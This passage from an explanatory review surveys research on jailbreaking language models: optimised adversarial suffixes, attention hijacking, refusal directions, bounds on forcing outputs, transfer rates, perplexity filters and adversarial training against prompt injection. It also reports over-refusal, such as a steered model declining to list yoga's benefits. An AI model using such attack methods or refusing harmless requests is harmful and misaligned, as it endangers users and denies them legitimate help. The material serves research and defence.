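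Ma and colleagues tested the method on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. But on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

### Models still represent harm deep into a reply

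Zhang and colleagues found that a model can continue a harmful answer while still representing it internally as harmful. They interrupted replies at various points, inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. A simple linear classifier could use this activity to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The same kind of classifier was consistently less accurate at the last token the model had written.

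Reinserting the assistant tokens also made the models refuse more often. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in 79–94% of cases with reinsertion and at most 1.3% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without reinsertion, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse right after these tokens, so reinserting them may trigger a new decision about whether to refuse.

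Zhang and colleagues describe this as unlocking the model's innate safety. The classifier results alone don't support that claim, because a classifier might also detect the subject of a harmful answer from hundreds of its tokens in a model that has only been pretrained. The renewed refusals are stronger evidence because they come from the model itself. But in a DeepSeek model, reinsertion restored refusals less reliably even though the classifier still worked almost perfectly. This suggests that recognizing harm and refusing to contribute to it are partly separate.

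### Attention hijacking

The reply begins right after the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so each layer's attention step has to gather what the model needs from the user's message into those tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that GCG suffixes take over this step.

Researchers ran GCG 1,200 times on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, optimizing each suffix for one harmful request, and tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20–60%. The researchers then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which consistently made the attacks fail. Blocking the flow from the suffix to the reply itself only occasionally affected the attacks.

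Blocking the same flow also stopped most attacks in which the reply already began with an agreeable phrase. This is evidence against the simplest version of the shallow-alignment account, in which a suffix only has to get the model to agree. Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same requests and copied the attention results at the assistant tokens from each successful attack into its failed counterpart. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

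To measure how much a suffix contributes, they used the fact that the output of an attention step, Y, is a sum of vectors from earlier tokens. If Yₛ is the part from the suffix, its dominance score is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

For example, suppose Y is (2, 0), with (1.8, 0.5) coming from the suffix and (0.2, −0.5) from everything else. The suffix scores 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the rest scores 0.1. The scores for all parts of the input always add up to 1.

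In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including jailbreak instructions written by people. The contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in layer 20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The relationship held even when the researchers calculated the scores only from requests the model had refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

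In a first experiment, the researchers then made the GCG search favour suffixes that attract more attention, to strengthen the effect. In a second, to weaken it, they took the 1% of attention contributions from the user's message with the highest attention scores and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The table gives the average share of requests that a suffix worked on in the first experiment and the success rate of a fixed set of attacks in the second.

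| Model | Standard GCG | Effect strengthened | Attacks on normal model | Effect suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

Both experiments support the idea that hijacking helps cause the jailbreaks, though the gain for Qwen in the first is small compared with its margin of error. Suppression lowered scores on two tests of general ability by no more than about two points. However, the attacks used to test suppression were optimized against normal models, and an attacker who optimized against a model with suppression switched on might do better.

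### Attack tokens before the request

GCG normally places its tokens after the request, but can also place them before it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared the two positions on five models with about 7 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Neither position was consistently better. Attacks before the request succeeded more often on Qwen 2.5 (60%, against 45% for attacks after it) and less often on Mistral (71% against 94%), and the two positions differed little on Llama 2 (35% against 40%).

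When the attack tokens came last, the model attended more to them in its later layers, as earlier work had found. When they came first, most layers attended more to the harmful request, but the attacks still worked. Eddoubi and colleagues call it "myopic" to judge what matters by attention alone, and suggest also studying other internal signals, such as refusal directions.

This result limits the hijacking account but doesn't refute it. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from tokens in the reply, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the last token before the reply. The dominance score also includes the size and direction of the vector that each token contributes, which attention weights leave out.

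Token order matters too, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. A suffix can't alter how the model represents the request before it, so it has to compete with the request at later positions. Tokens placed before the request can alter its representation from the first layer onward. The model might then attend closely to a request whose meaning has already changed. This would explain why the attention looks normal, although Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this.

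### The refusal direction

A model's activity at any position is a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal corresponds to movement in one particular direction in this space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each one, the team averaged the activity for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

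r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated this difference at several positions in every layer, then kept the one that most affected refusals while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

To test whether r causes refusal, they removed it from the model's activity. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, an activity vector x becomes

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For instance, removing the component along r̂ = (0, 1) turns the vector (3, 4) into (3, 0). With this component removed, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

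Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model from each family, scores on three standard tests changed by no more than 1.5 points. This suggests that fine-tuning bypasses harmful abilities in these models without removing them, as Lee and colleagues had found in the much smaller GPT-2.

The word "single" in the title is too strong for Llama 2. After the team removed the direction from the 7-billion-parameter version, 79.9% of attempts on one benchmark produced harmful answers without a system prompt, compared with 22.6% with the model's default safety prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than this direction must have maintained many of the refusals. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

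Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. They added a suffix to 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B would otherwise refuse. With a random suffix of the same length, the activity just before the reply still pointed strongly in the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the activity looked much like that for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (separate units within the attention steps) that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This agrees with the later work on hijacking, but the test covered only one suffix and one small model.

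### More than one direction

Later studies describe a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals are more similar to each other than to refusals of tasks that a model can't do or that the user hasn't explained clearly. Yet steering a model along any of these directions has much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

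*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarizes two more findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the user's request, and refusal, at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits the results on long replies, where a classifier could detect harm even though the model kept writing.

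Cakar and colleagues tested suffixes optimized to suppress Llama 2's refusal direction. The usual refusal phrases were missing from 76–91% of the replies, but a safety classifier judged only 0–4% of the replies harmful. If refusal depended only on that direction, a suffix that suppressed it should have been enough to produce harmful answers. When the team removed the direction from the model itself, the same classifier judged 62% of the replies harmful.

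The suffixes may not have weakened the direction enough, since each search lasted only 200 steps. Ordinary GCG produced no harmful answers under the same conditions, although it does much better with longer searches. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 resists such attacks.

### Forced digits and forced endings

The three explanations can all be true, because they describe different stages of a jailbreak. Attention shifts from the request to the suffix, which weakens the refusal signal. The model is then more likely to begin with an agreeable phrase, and once it has, its pretraining makes it likely to continue the answer. But the studies examined different stages in different models, so the full sequence is still a hypothesis.

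It also doesn't explain the numbers test, in which Llama 2 recited 15 random digits every time. The test contained no harmful request for the model to refuse. Llama 2 was cautious enough that it might have refused a string of gibberish, and the attack may have had to prevent that. But a model kept from refusing would normally ask what the user meant, not recite a particular series of digits.

Shallow alignment does not explain this result any better. A harmful answer can continue without further help from the attacker because each sentence makes the next one more predictable. But the first five digits of a random string reveal nothing about the sixth. A model that kept writing random digits would get the remaining ten right once in 10 billion attempts. The attack string must therefore have influenced every digit, not just the first few.

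Attention hijacking is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on harmful content. A string that dominates the last positions before a reply might push the model towards almost any opening. But Ben-Tov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, where the reply seldom depended on information passing to it directly from the suffix. To recite 15 arbitrary digits, a model would probably need to refer back to the attack string as it writes. Repeating their blocking experiment on the numbers test would show whether it does.

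The same problem arises with the strings that made Llama 2 end its reply immediately. They only had to make one special token likely, and the result contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Other strings made the model refuse whatever text came before them, which is the opposite of losing the ability to refuse. Part of the weakness must therefore be that a suitable input can control a model's output whether or not safety is involved. Safety fine-tuning did not create this problem, and training a model to refuse more reliably would not necessarily solve it.

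In one of Geiping and colleagues' profanity attacks, a string made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 start its reply with an insult, but the model then said, "This is a safe and respectful space!" The string controlled the first few tokens, but the model's safety training still affected what followed. An insult is complete after two words, so the model had no harmful answer to continue. If the reply had begun with dangerous instructions instead, most of the harmful text would still have been to come.

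Controlling the form of a reply can also weaken refusals directly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports this effect for multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, when the model must answer with one letter. The study compares activity in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with the models' refusal directions. A single letter leaves no room for an apology or explanation, so a format requirement can affect safety even without an argument for answering.

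## How much output an input can force

The numbers test showed that an input can control a model's output even when there is nothing to refuse. For theoretical support, Geiping and colleagues cited a 2023 theorem. In their summary, if a behaviour has any chance of occurring in a model, a long enough prompt will bring it out, whatever safety training the model has had. Their summary is close to the actual theorem, which holds only under assumptions that a real model may not meet.

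### A theorem about unwanted behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

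P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

It is as though someone chose one of two authors at the start, the bad one with probability α, and that author then wrote the whole text. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than 0.
- The bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- Text can tell the components apart. In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. (One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.)

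For any ε above 0, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The formula depends on α only through its logarithm, so making the bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling text from the bad component.

A simplified example shows why this works. By Bayes' theorem, a prompt s changes the weight of the bad component from α to

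w = 1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)])

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt provides one nat of evidence for P₋. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are about eⁿ to a million.

| Sentences | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 19 | 99.4% |

The first ten sentences have little visible effect, but the next nine raise the bad component's weight above 99%. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more sentences to reach the same level.

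Wolf and colleagues also looked at common defences. If a developer samples several replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by the logarithm of the number of replies, divided by β. In the example, choosing the best of 100 replies would add about five sentences. Under some further assumptions, a protective system prompt lengthens the necessary attack in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies become evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

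The team tried the recipe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts sampled from this copy made the chat model misbehave after about three sentences, as expected from the fitted values of α and β, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. For the behaviours they tested, the estimates of α ranged from about one in 70 million to one in 10 trillion, and β was between 5 and 20 nats.

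Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but more distinctive (higher β), and so easier to bring out. In an invented example, a behaviour with α = 1% and β = 0.2 takes 46 sentences to reach 99%, while one with α = 0.0001% and β = 1 takes 19.

### Whether a model is such a mixture

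The mixture alone is a weak assumption, since training text comes from many sources that can always be sorted into a worse group and a better one. The stronger assumption is that a component with a fixed weight stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable at any length.

A model can have a nonzero probability of behaving badly without any prompt being able to raise that probability. For example, if a machine ignores its prompt and swears at random in one sentence out of a hundred, no prompt can make it swear more often. The theorem does not apply to this machine because α, the weight of the badly behaved component, is 0. A component that always swore would produce n rude sentences in a row with certainty, while the machine does so with probability 0.01ⁿ. The component's weight could therefore be no more than 0.01ⁿ for every n, and only 0 satisfies that. So even if a language model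 gives every reply a nonzero probability, that doesn't show that α is above zero.

Real models respond to their context, and some evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves α above zero. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial text from five random processes, so that the data was a true mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on text from one process and tested how quickly examples in the prompt brought the others back. They fitted the results with a formula based on Bayes' theorem that separates the weight a model gives each process from its knowledge of that process. Light fine-tuning changed mainly the weights. Heavier fine-tuning eventually suppressed knowledge of the other processes too, but this took more fine-tuning in larger models.

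The team also compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training had made harmful behaviour initially less likely, but the chat model could still learn it from examples in the prompt. In the theorem's terms, safety training had reduced α, but not to zero.

This evidence depends on the formula being the right description. On the artificial data, all three rival curves the team tried fitted slightly better, and none of them has a Bayesian interpretation. The Bayesian formula did best only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues also mention rival theories, such as that a model learns from its prompt by something like gradient descent.

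Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem fits attacks that fill the prompt with bad examples better than attacks that add a string of brackets and word fragments, because its prompts are passages of bad behaviour. It also concerns the general character of the next sentence, so applying it to the numbers test would require a component of Llama 2 that recites one particular 15-digit number whatever the prompt, and there is no reason to expect one.

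*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a broader result without assuming a mixture. For almost any setting of its weights, a GPT-style network can produce every possible output, given the right input. The proof relies on the fact that each layer rescales its input to a standard size, transforms it, and adds the result to the original input. The added result stays within limits however large the original input is.

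Suppose the input and output are single numbers, the part added to the input always lies between −3 and 3, and the desired output is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10 and an input of 13 gives at least 10, so if the output changes smoothly, some input in between gives exactly 10. Topology extends this kind of argument to the long lists of numbers in a real network.

However, these inputs can be any lists of numbers, while typed text can supply only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, so the proof doesn't show that a suitable text exists. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

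### Attack length and target length

To study how many tokens a typed attack needs to force a given amount of output, Geiping and colleagues repeated the numbers test with different lengths of attack and target. Longer targets needed longer attacks, and the results broadly supported their guess that the two lengths are proportional. But GCG's results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not establish the exact relationship, and they thought the attack might have to grow faster than the target.

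How quickly attack length grows with target length matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose, for illustration, that forcing 15 digits takes a 256-token attack and the model's limit is 4,096 tokens, 16 times as many. An attacker could then force about 240 digits if attack length is proportional to target length, but only about 60 if doubling the target length quadruples the attack length.

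Geiping and colleagues warn that the curve depends heavily on the optimiser. A weak optimiser has more trouble with long targets, which could make the curve bend upwards even if the model is no harder to control. *Claudini* later showed that, on Qwen 2.5, the best agent-designed method came far closer to forcing random targets than GCG did. There was no such improvement on Llama 2, the model used in the numbers test, so its curve may be harder to change with a better optimiser.

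Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had measured the same relationship on a much smaller model of 70 million parameters. He gave it 40 random tokens and replaced them one at a time from the start, trying every vocabulary entry at each position. An attack succeeded if the model's most probable continuation exactly matched the random target.

| Target (tokens) | Attack tokens for a 50% success rate | Attack tokens per target token |
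|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

These figures look roughly proportional to target length. But three short targets show little about the shape of the curve, and the search never revised a token it had already chosen.

Fort also attacked the numbers inside the same model directly, and controlling the embedding at one position was enough to determine about 24 output tokens. An embedding holds far more information than a token ID, but the two attacks had similar power for each bit the attacker controlled. Fort takes this as support for the idea that an attack's power depends mainly on how much of the input the attacker controls compared with how much output they want to force.

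### The counting bound

Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one reply. An attacker who wants to be able to force any of N replies therefore needs at least N different prompts, whatever the model or optimiser.

There are 10¹⁵ strings of 15 digits, so choosing one takes about 50 bits of information. In the numbers test, the attacker could use 25,420 ASCII tokens, each carrying about 14.6 bits. Three tokens allow about 1.6 × 10¹³ prompts, enough to force at most 1.6% of the numbers. The attacker therefore needs at least four tokens, which allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ prompts, to be able to force every number. The same limit applies when the model samples its replies, if the chosen number must appear more than half the time, because each prompt can have only one reply that likely.

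The experiment used 256 tokens, 64 times the minimum. The team chose that length, and a shorter string might have worked, so the gap does not measure how well Llama 2 resists attack. The bound is also very optimistic, because it allows for a model in which almost every short prompt produces a different number, while most prompts to a real chat model produce ordinary sentences. It also does not set a minimum prompt length for any particular target. For example, a short question about pi could produce its first 15 digits, because a model can memorise them.

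The gap means that counting alone cannot rule out much shorter attacks, so it gives no guarantee to a developer who, for instance, limits messages to 100 tokens. *Claudini*'s test was much closer to the limit. Each target was ten tokens drawn from almost the whole vocabulary, so an attacker needs about ten input tokens to be able to force every possible target, and the test allowed 15. The low loss on Qwen 2.5 suggests that optimisers can sometimes work near the limit. On Llama 2, the targets remained unlikely even with the best method.

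### Prompts as control signals

Engineers use control theory to work out which states a machine can reach through its controls. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to prompts. Their starting state is text that the user cannot change, and the control signal is a prompt of up to k tokens placed before it. The reachable set contains every output that such a prompt can produce under greedy decoding. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs lie outside this set.

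The team tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. They used greedy search for the shortest prompts and GCG for longer ones.

| Desired next token | Share reached with up to 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next | over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely choices | at least 85% |
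| Any token, from most to least likely (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search could reach, those that started out unlikely did not need noticeably longer prompts. A low initial probability is therefore poor protection against a prompt chosen to force a particular token.

The last row agrees surprisingly well with Fort's result. He needed 11.7 tokens to force a random token half the time, and Bhargava and colleagues did it 46% of the time with ten, although their model was about a hundred times larger and they searched differently. The agreement could be a coincidence. All these percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would have worked.

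To prove that an output is out of reach, the team analysed a single attention step. Its output is a sum of contributions from the fixed text and from the attacker's tokens. Suppose the fixed text pushes the output away from the desired direction by an amount d, and each attacker's token can cancel at most γ (here a different quantity from the γ in the earlier theorem). The desired output is unreachable if

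d > kγ

If d is 6 and γ is 2, for example, one or two tokens cannot be enough, but three or more might be. The condition may explain why longer attacks are stronger, since more tokens can outweigh more of the surrounding text. But it covers only one attention step, and a full model has many, along with other components. The experiments covered only single output tokens from models without safety training, so neither result is much evidence about whether an input can force a long reply from a chat model.

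Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, studied ordinary conversation instead of optimised strings. They asked whether a user can steer properties such as a reply's length or formality to any desired value from any starting point. They sample prompts and record which values appear. For N possible values, the number of samples they need is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Drawing enough samples gives a confidence of 1 − δ that they include every value whose probability is at least p. For ten values, with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The models were hard to control even on simple tasks, and the results depended strongly on the model and the task.

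That is compatible with the success of adversarial strings, because the two kinds of study measure different things. *GenCtrl* counts a value as out of reach if ordinary prompts almost never produce it, even if one carefully chosen string would produce it every time. An attacker needs only that one string, so a model can be hard for users to steer and still be easy to attack.

### Asking the model to repeat the target

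A simpler way to make a chat model produce a particular number is to ask it to repeat the number. Such a request would normally be much shorter than 256 tokens. *Claudini* acknowledges that its task has this solution, since the input was longer than the target. GPT-5.5 found this shortcut within eight attempts, when it started its search from a string that already contained the target. The resulting method had an average loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen 2.5, lower than any of the genuine optimisers the agents designed for that model.

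An optimised string may also work as a garbled request to copy something. Some of the strings that made models swear contained the insult, and the refund strings contained scrambled pieces of the promised reply. If the strings in the numbers test work entirely this way, Llama 2 is only following an instruction that people can't read.

But copying can't explain every result. In the translation attack, strings of Chinese characters made Llama 2 output a web address that was new to it, even though the tokens allowed in the attack could not spell that address. Geiping and colleagues call this a surprising amount of leverage, because tokens of one kind controlled output of a very different kind.

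Another check is whether the attack is shorter than its target. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses this check to detect memorised text, comparing the length of a text with that of the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding. A three-token prompt that produces a 30-token sentence can't contain the sentence, so the model must supply most of it from what it has learned. The 256-token attack on 15 digits fails this check because it is much longer than its target.

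For safety, whether the output overrides an instruction or a trained refusal matters more than whether the string contains its target. Reciting harmless digits on request overrides neither, so the numbers test is evidence of precise control but not of danger. The system-prompt attack is more serious because the model was explicitly told to keep the text secret and the attacker could not have included it in the string. The refund attack also made the model break a direct instruction, and the insults went against its training even when the string contained them.

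*Claudini* includes a test of this kind on a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in other material. GPT-5.5's shortcut did worse than the best tuned version of an older method. The leading agent-designed optimisers succeeded every time on the larger version of the model.

A plain request to repeat something can also override the user's instructions if it comes from the wrong source, as in prompt injection.

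## Transfer to deployed models, and how well defences hold

GCG requires the target model's weights, which people who hide instructions in emails or web pages rarely have. Geiping and colleagues attacked only models that anyone can download. But an attacker can optimise a string on an open model and try it on a closed one, so the danger to commercial services depends on how often such strings transfer and on the defences developers have since added.

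### Using a suffix on a different model

Zou and colleagues reported high transfer rates in 2023. They optimised suffixes on two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent commercial models 388 harmful requests with these suffixes added. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked.

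| Model | No attack | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues thought this might have helped suffixes developed on Vicuna work on OpenAI's models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM 2. They almost always failed on Claude 2. All five models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

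*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports much less transfer, with poor and inconsistent results from optimised strings across 13 open models. Models that had preference training (learning from comparisons of better and worse replies) were very hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimised on the model itself. Models that had learned safety only from example replies were much easier. This is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' finding that one string worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2, which had extensive preference training. A weaker search could explain some of the resistance Meade and colleagues saw.

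Eddoubi and colleagues compared attack tokens placed before and after the request, and also tried each string on the four other models in the study, all open. The next table covers the strings optimised as suffixes. Each range gives the lowest and highest success rates for suffixes from the four other models.

| Target model | Its own suffixes | Others' suffixes, after the request | Others' suffixes, in either position |
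|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45% | 0–4% | 0–5% |
| DeepSeek | 11% | 10–20% | 12–27% |
| Mistral | 94% | 33–44% | 39–59% |
| Vicuna | 91% | 15–25% | 52–73% |

The last column counts a string as successful if it works in either position. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate substantially, so a test that only puts the string at the end can badly underestimate transfer. But the study has no figures for the same requests with random tokens or with no attack. Vicuna may answer many harmful requests whenever stray text comes first, in which case optimising the string adds little.

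No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, although suffixes made with its own gradients worked on 40% of requests. On DeepSeek, suffixes from Qwen and Llama 2 did better than DeepSeek's own, which suggests that the search on DeepSeek often got stuck before finding an effective suffix. Suffixes from small open models therefore seem unreliable against a model with different training, but their failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

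### Filters for improbable text

Most optimised strings look like nothing a person would write, so a cheap defence is to reject improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability a language model gives to token i after the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 5%, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 0.01%, it is 10,000.

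A filter that averages perplexity over a whole message can miss a short adversarial suffix attached to a long, ordinary request. For example, if a 100-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 56. The filter can avoid this by measuring short stretches of text separately, so that the suffix stands out.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions of the filter. They caught the standard GCG suffixes but also flagged roughly one in ten ordinary requests. Language models can assign low probability to code, product numbers and mixed languages.

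That error rate is too high for a filter that rejects every message it flags. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack but also flags 10% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 100 attacks and about 100,000 harmless ones. Jain and colleagues thought such a filter more useful for deciding which messages need further checks. They also tried having a second model reword each message, which breaks up an exact sequence of tokens but can lose details the user cares about.

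Perplexity also depends on which model computes it, so two filters may disagree about the same text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), whose team again included Geiping, replaced the neural network with simple counts in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens. With pairs of tokens, the probability that b follows a is

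p(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

If a token occurs a million times in the reference text and another follows it in 50,000 of those cases, the second has a 5% probability of following the first. The researchers took their counts from a trillion tokens. Anyone can look up which pairs made a string suspicious, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

They used the measure mainly to compare attacks fairly, by limiting how improbable each attack's text could be. Under this limit, jailbreaks of recent safety-trained models succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported, though optimised attacks still did better than attacks written by language models. The effective strings relied on pairs that real text rarely or never contains, including pairs typical of Reddit and of code. This fits what Geiping and colleagues had noticed in their own strings, and is better evidence because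 it comes from counts rather than from reading the strings for familiar patterns.

Perplexity filters can do little against injections written in ordinary English. An instruction to mark a message as read, for example, is probable text. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and neither affects its perplexity.

### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model to respond correctly to attacks, which is called adversarial training. It has a long history in image recognition, where computing an attack takes a fraction of a second. By contrast, a standard GCG run takes about 256,000 forward passes, so generating a thousand new strings would take about 256 million. The strings also become outdated as training changes the model.

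Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts written by people, which take much less computation to produce, but optimised strings still worked against the resulting models. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed to train on GCG strings by keeping a pool of them and improving them a few steps at a time while the model trained, instead of starting a new search each time. The model became much more resistant to GCG but somewhat worse at conversation.

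OpenAI now uses a language model, GPT-Red, as an attacker. It writes an attack, observes how the target responds and tries again. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from the public contest on prompt injection. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Such an attacker can produce far more training material than people can, and its attacks resemble the readable instructions that agents encounter.

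OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a model that had this training. On the company's own tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that GPT-6 Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means attacks succeeded about 18 times less often. The tests use attacks from GPT-Red, the same system used in the training, so some of the gain may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

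To guard against this, half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test set came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Refusal rates were high overall. Astra also did better than earlier models in a further test, again with attackers absent from training, who could adjust their approach over several messages. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so adversarial training does not have to make a model overcautious. Some of the improvement may come from other changes to its training.

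### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to resist prompt injection. They added a role for untrusted material, such as a web page or email, to the chat template. The user's instruction goes in a separate, trusted role.

They trained the model on examples in which the untrusted material contains an instruction. Each example has a good reply, g, which does what the user asked, and a bad reply, b, which obeys the injected instruction. Direct preference optimisation then lowers the loss

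L = −log σ(β [log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where π gives the probabilities from the model in training, π₀ gives those from the starting model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, π and π₀ are equal and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good reply and cuts that of the bad one to a hundredth. The loss falls to 0.46. The model can lower it further by making the gap between the two replies wider.

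The training examples covered general instructions, but the protection carried over to tool use and web browsing. The developers also report that the larger version, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is about as useful as commercial models with comparable defences. The burden falls mainly on whoever builds an application, because the software has to put every piece of text in the correct role and a mistake removes the protection. Some legitimate tasks also depend on instructions in data, such as when a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual.

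The defence is still learned behaviour, like the model's handling of the other roles in a chat template, and an optimiser can search for inputs that break it. *Claudini*, in which AI agents designed the attack algorithms, tests Meta-SecAlign on 50 held-out harmless instructions. Each instruction was in the trusted role, and the untrusted role contained an injection with 20 optimised tokens. An attack succeeded if the model wrote "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked.

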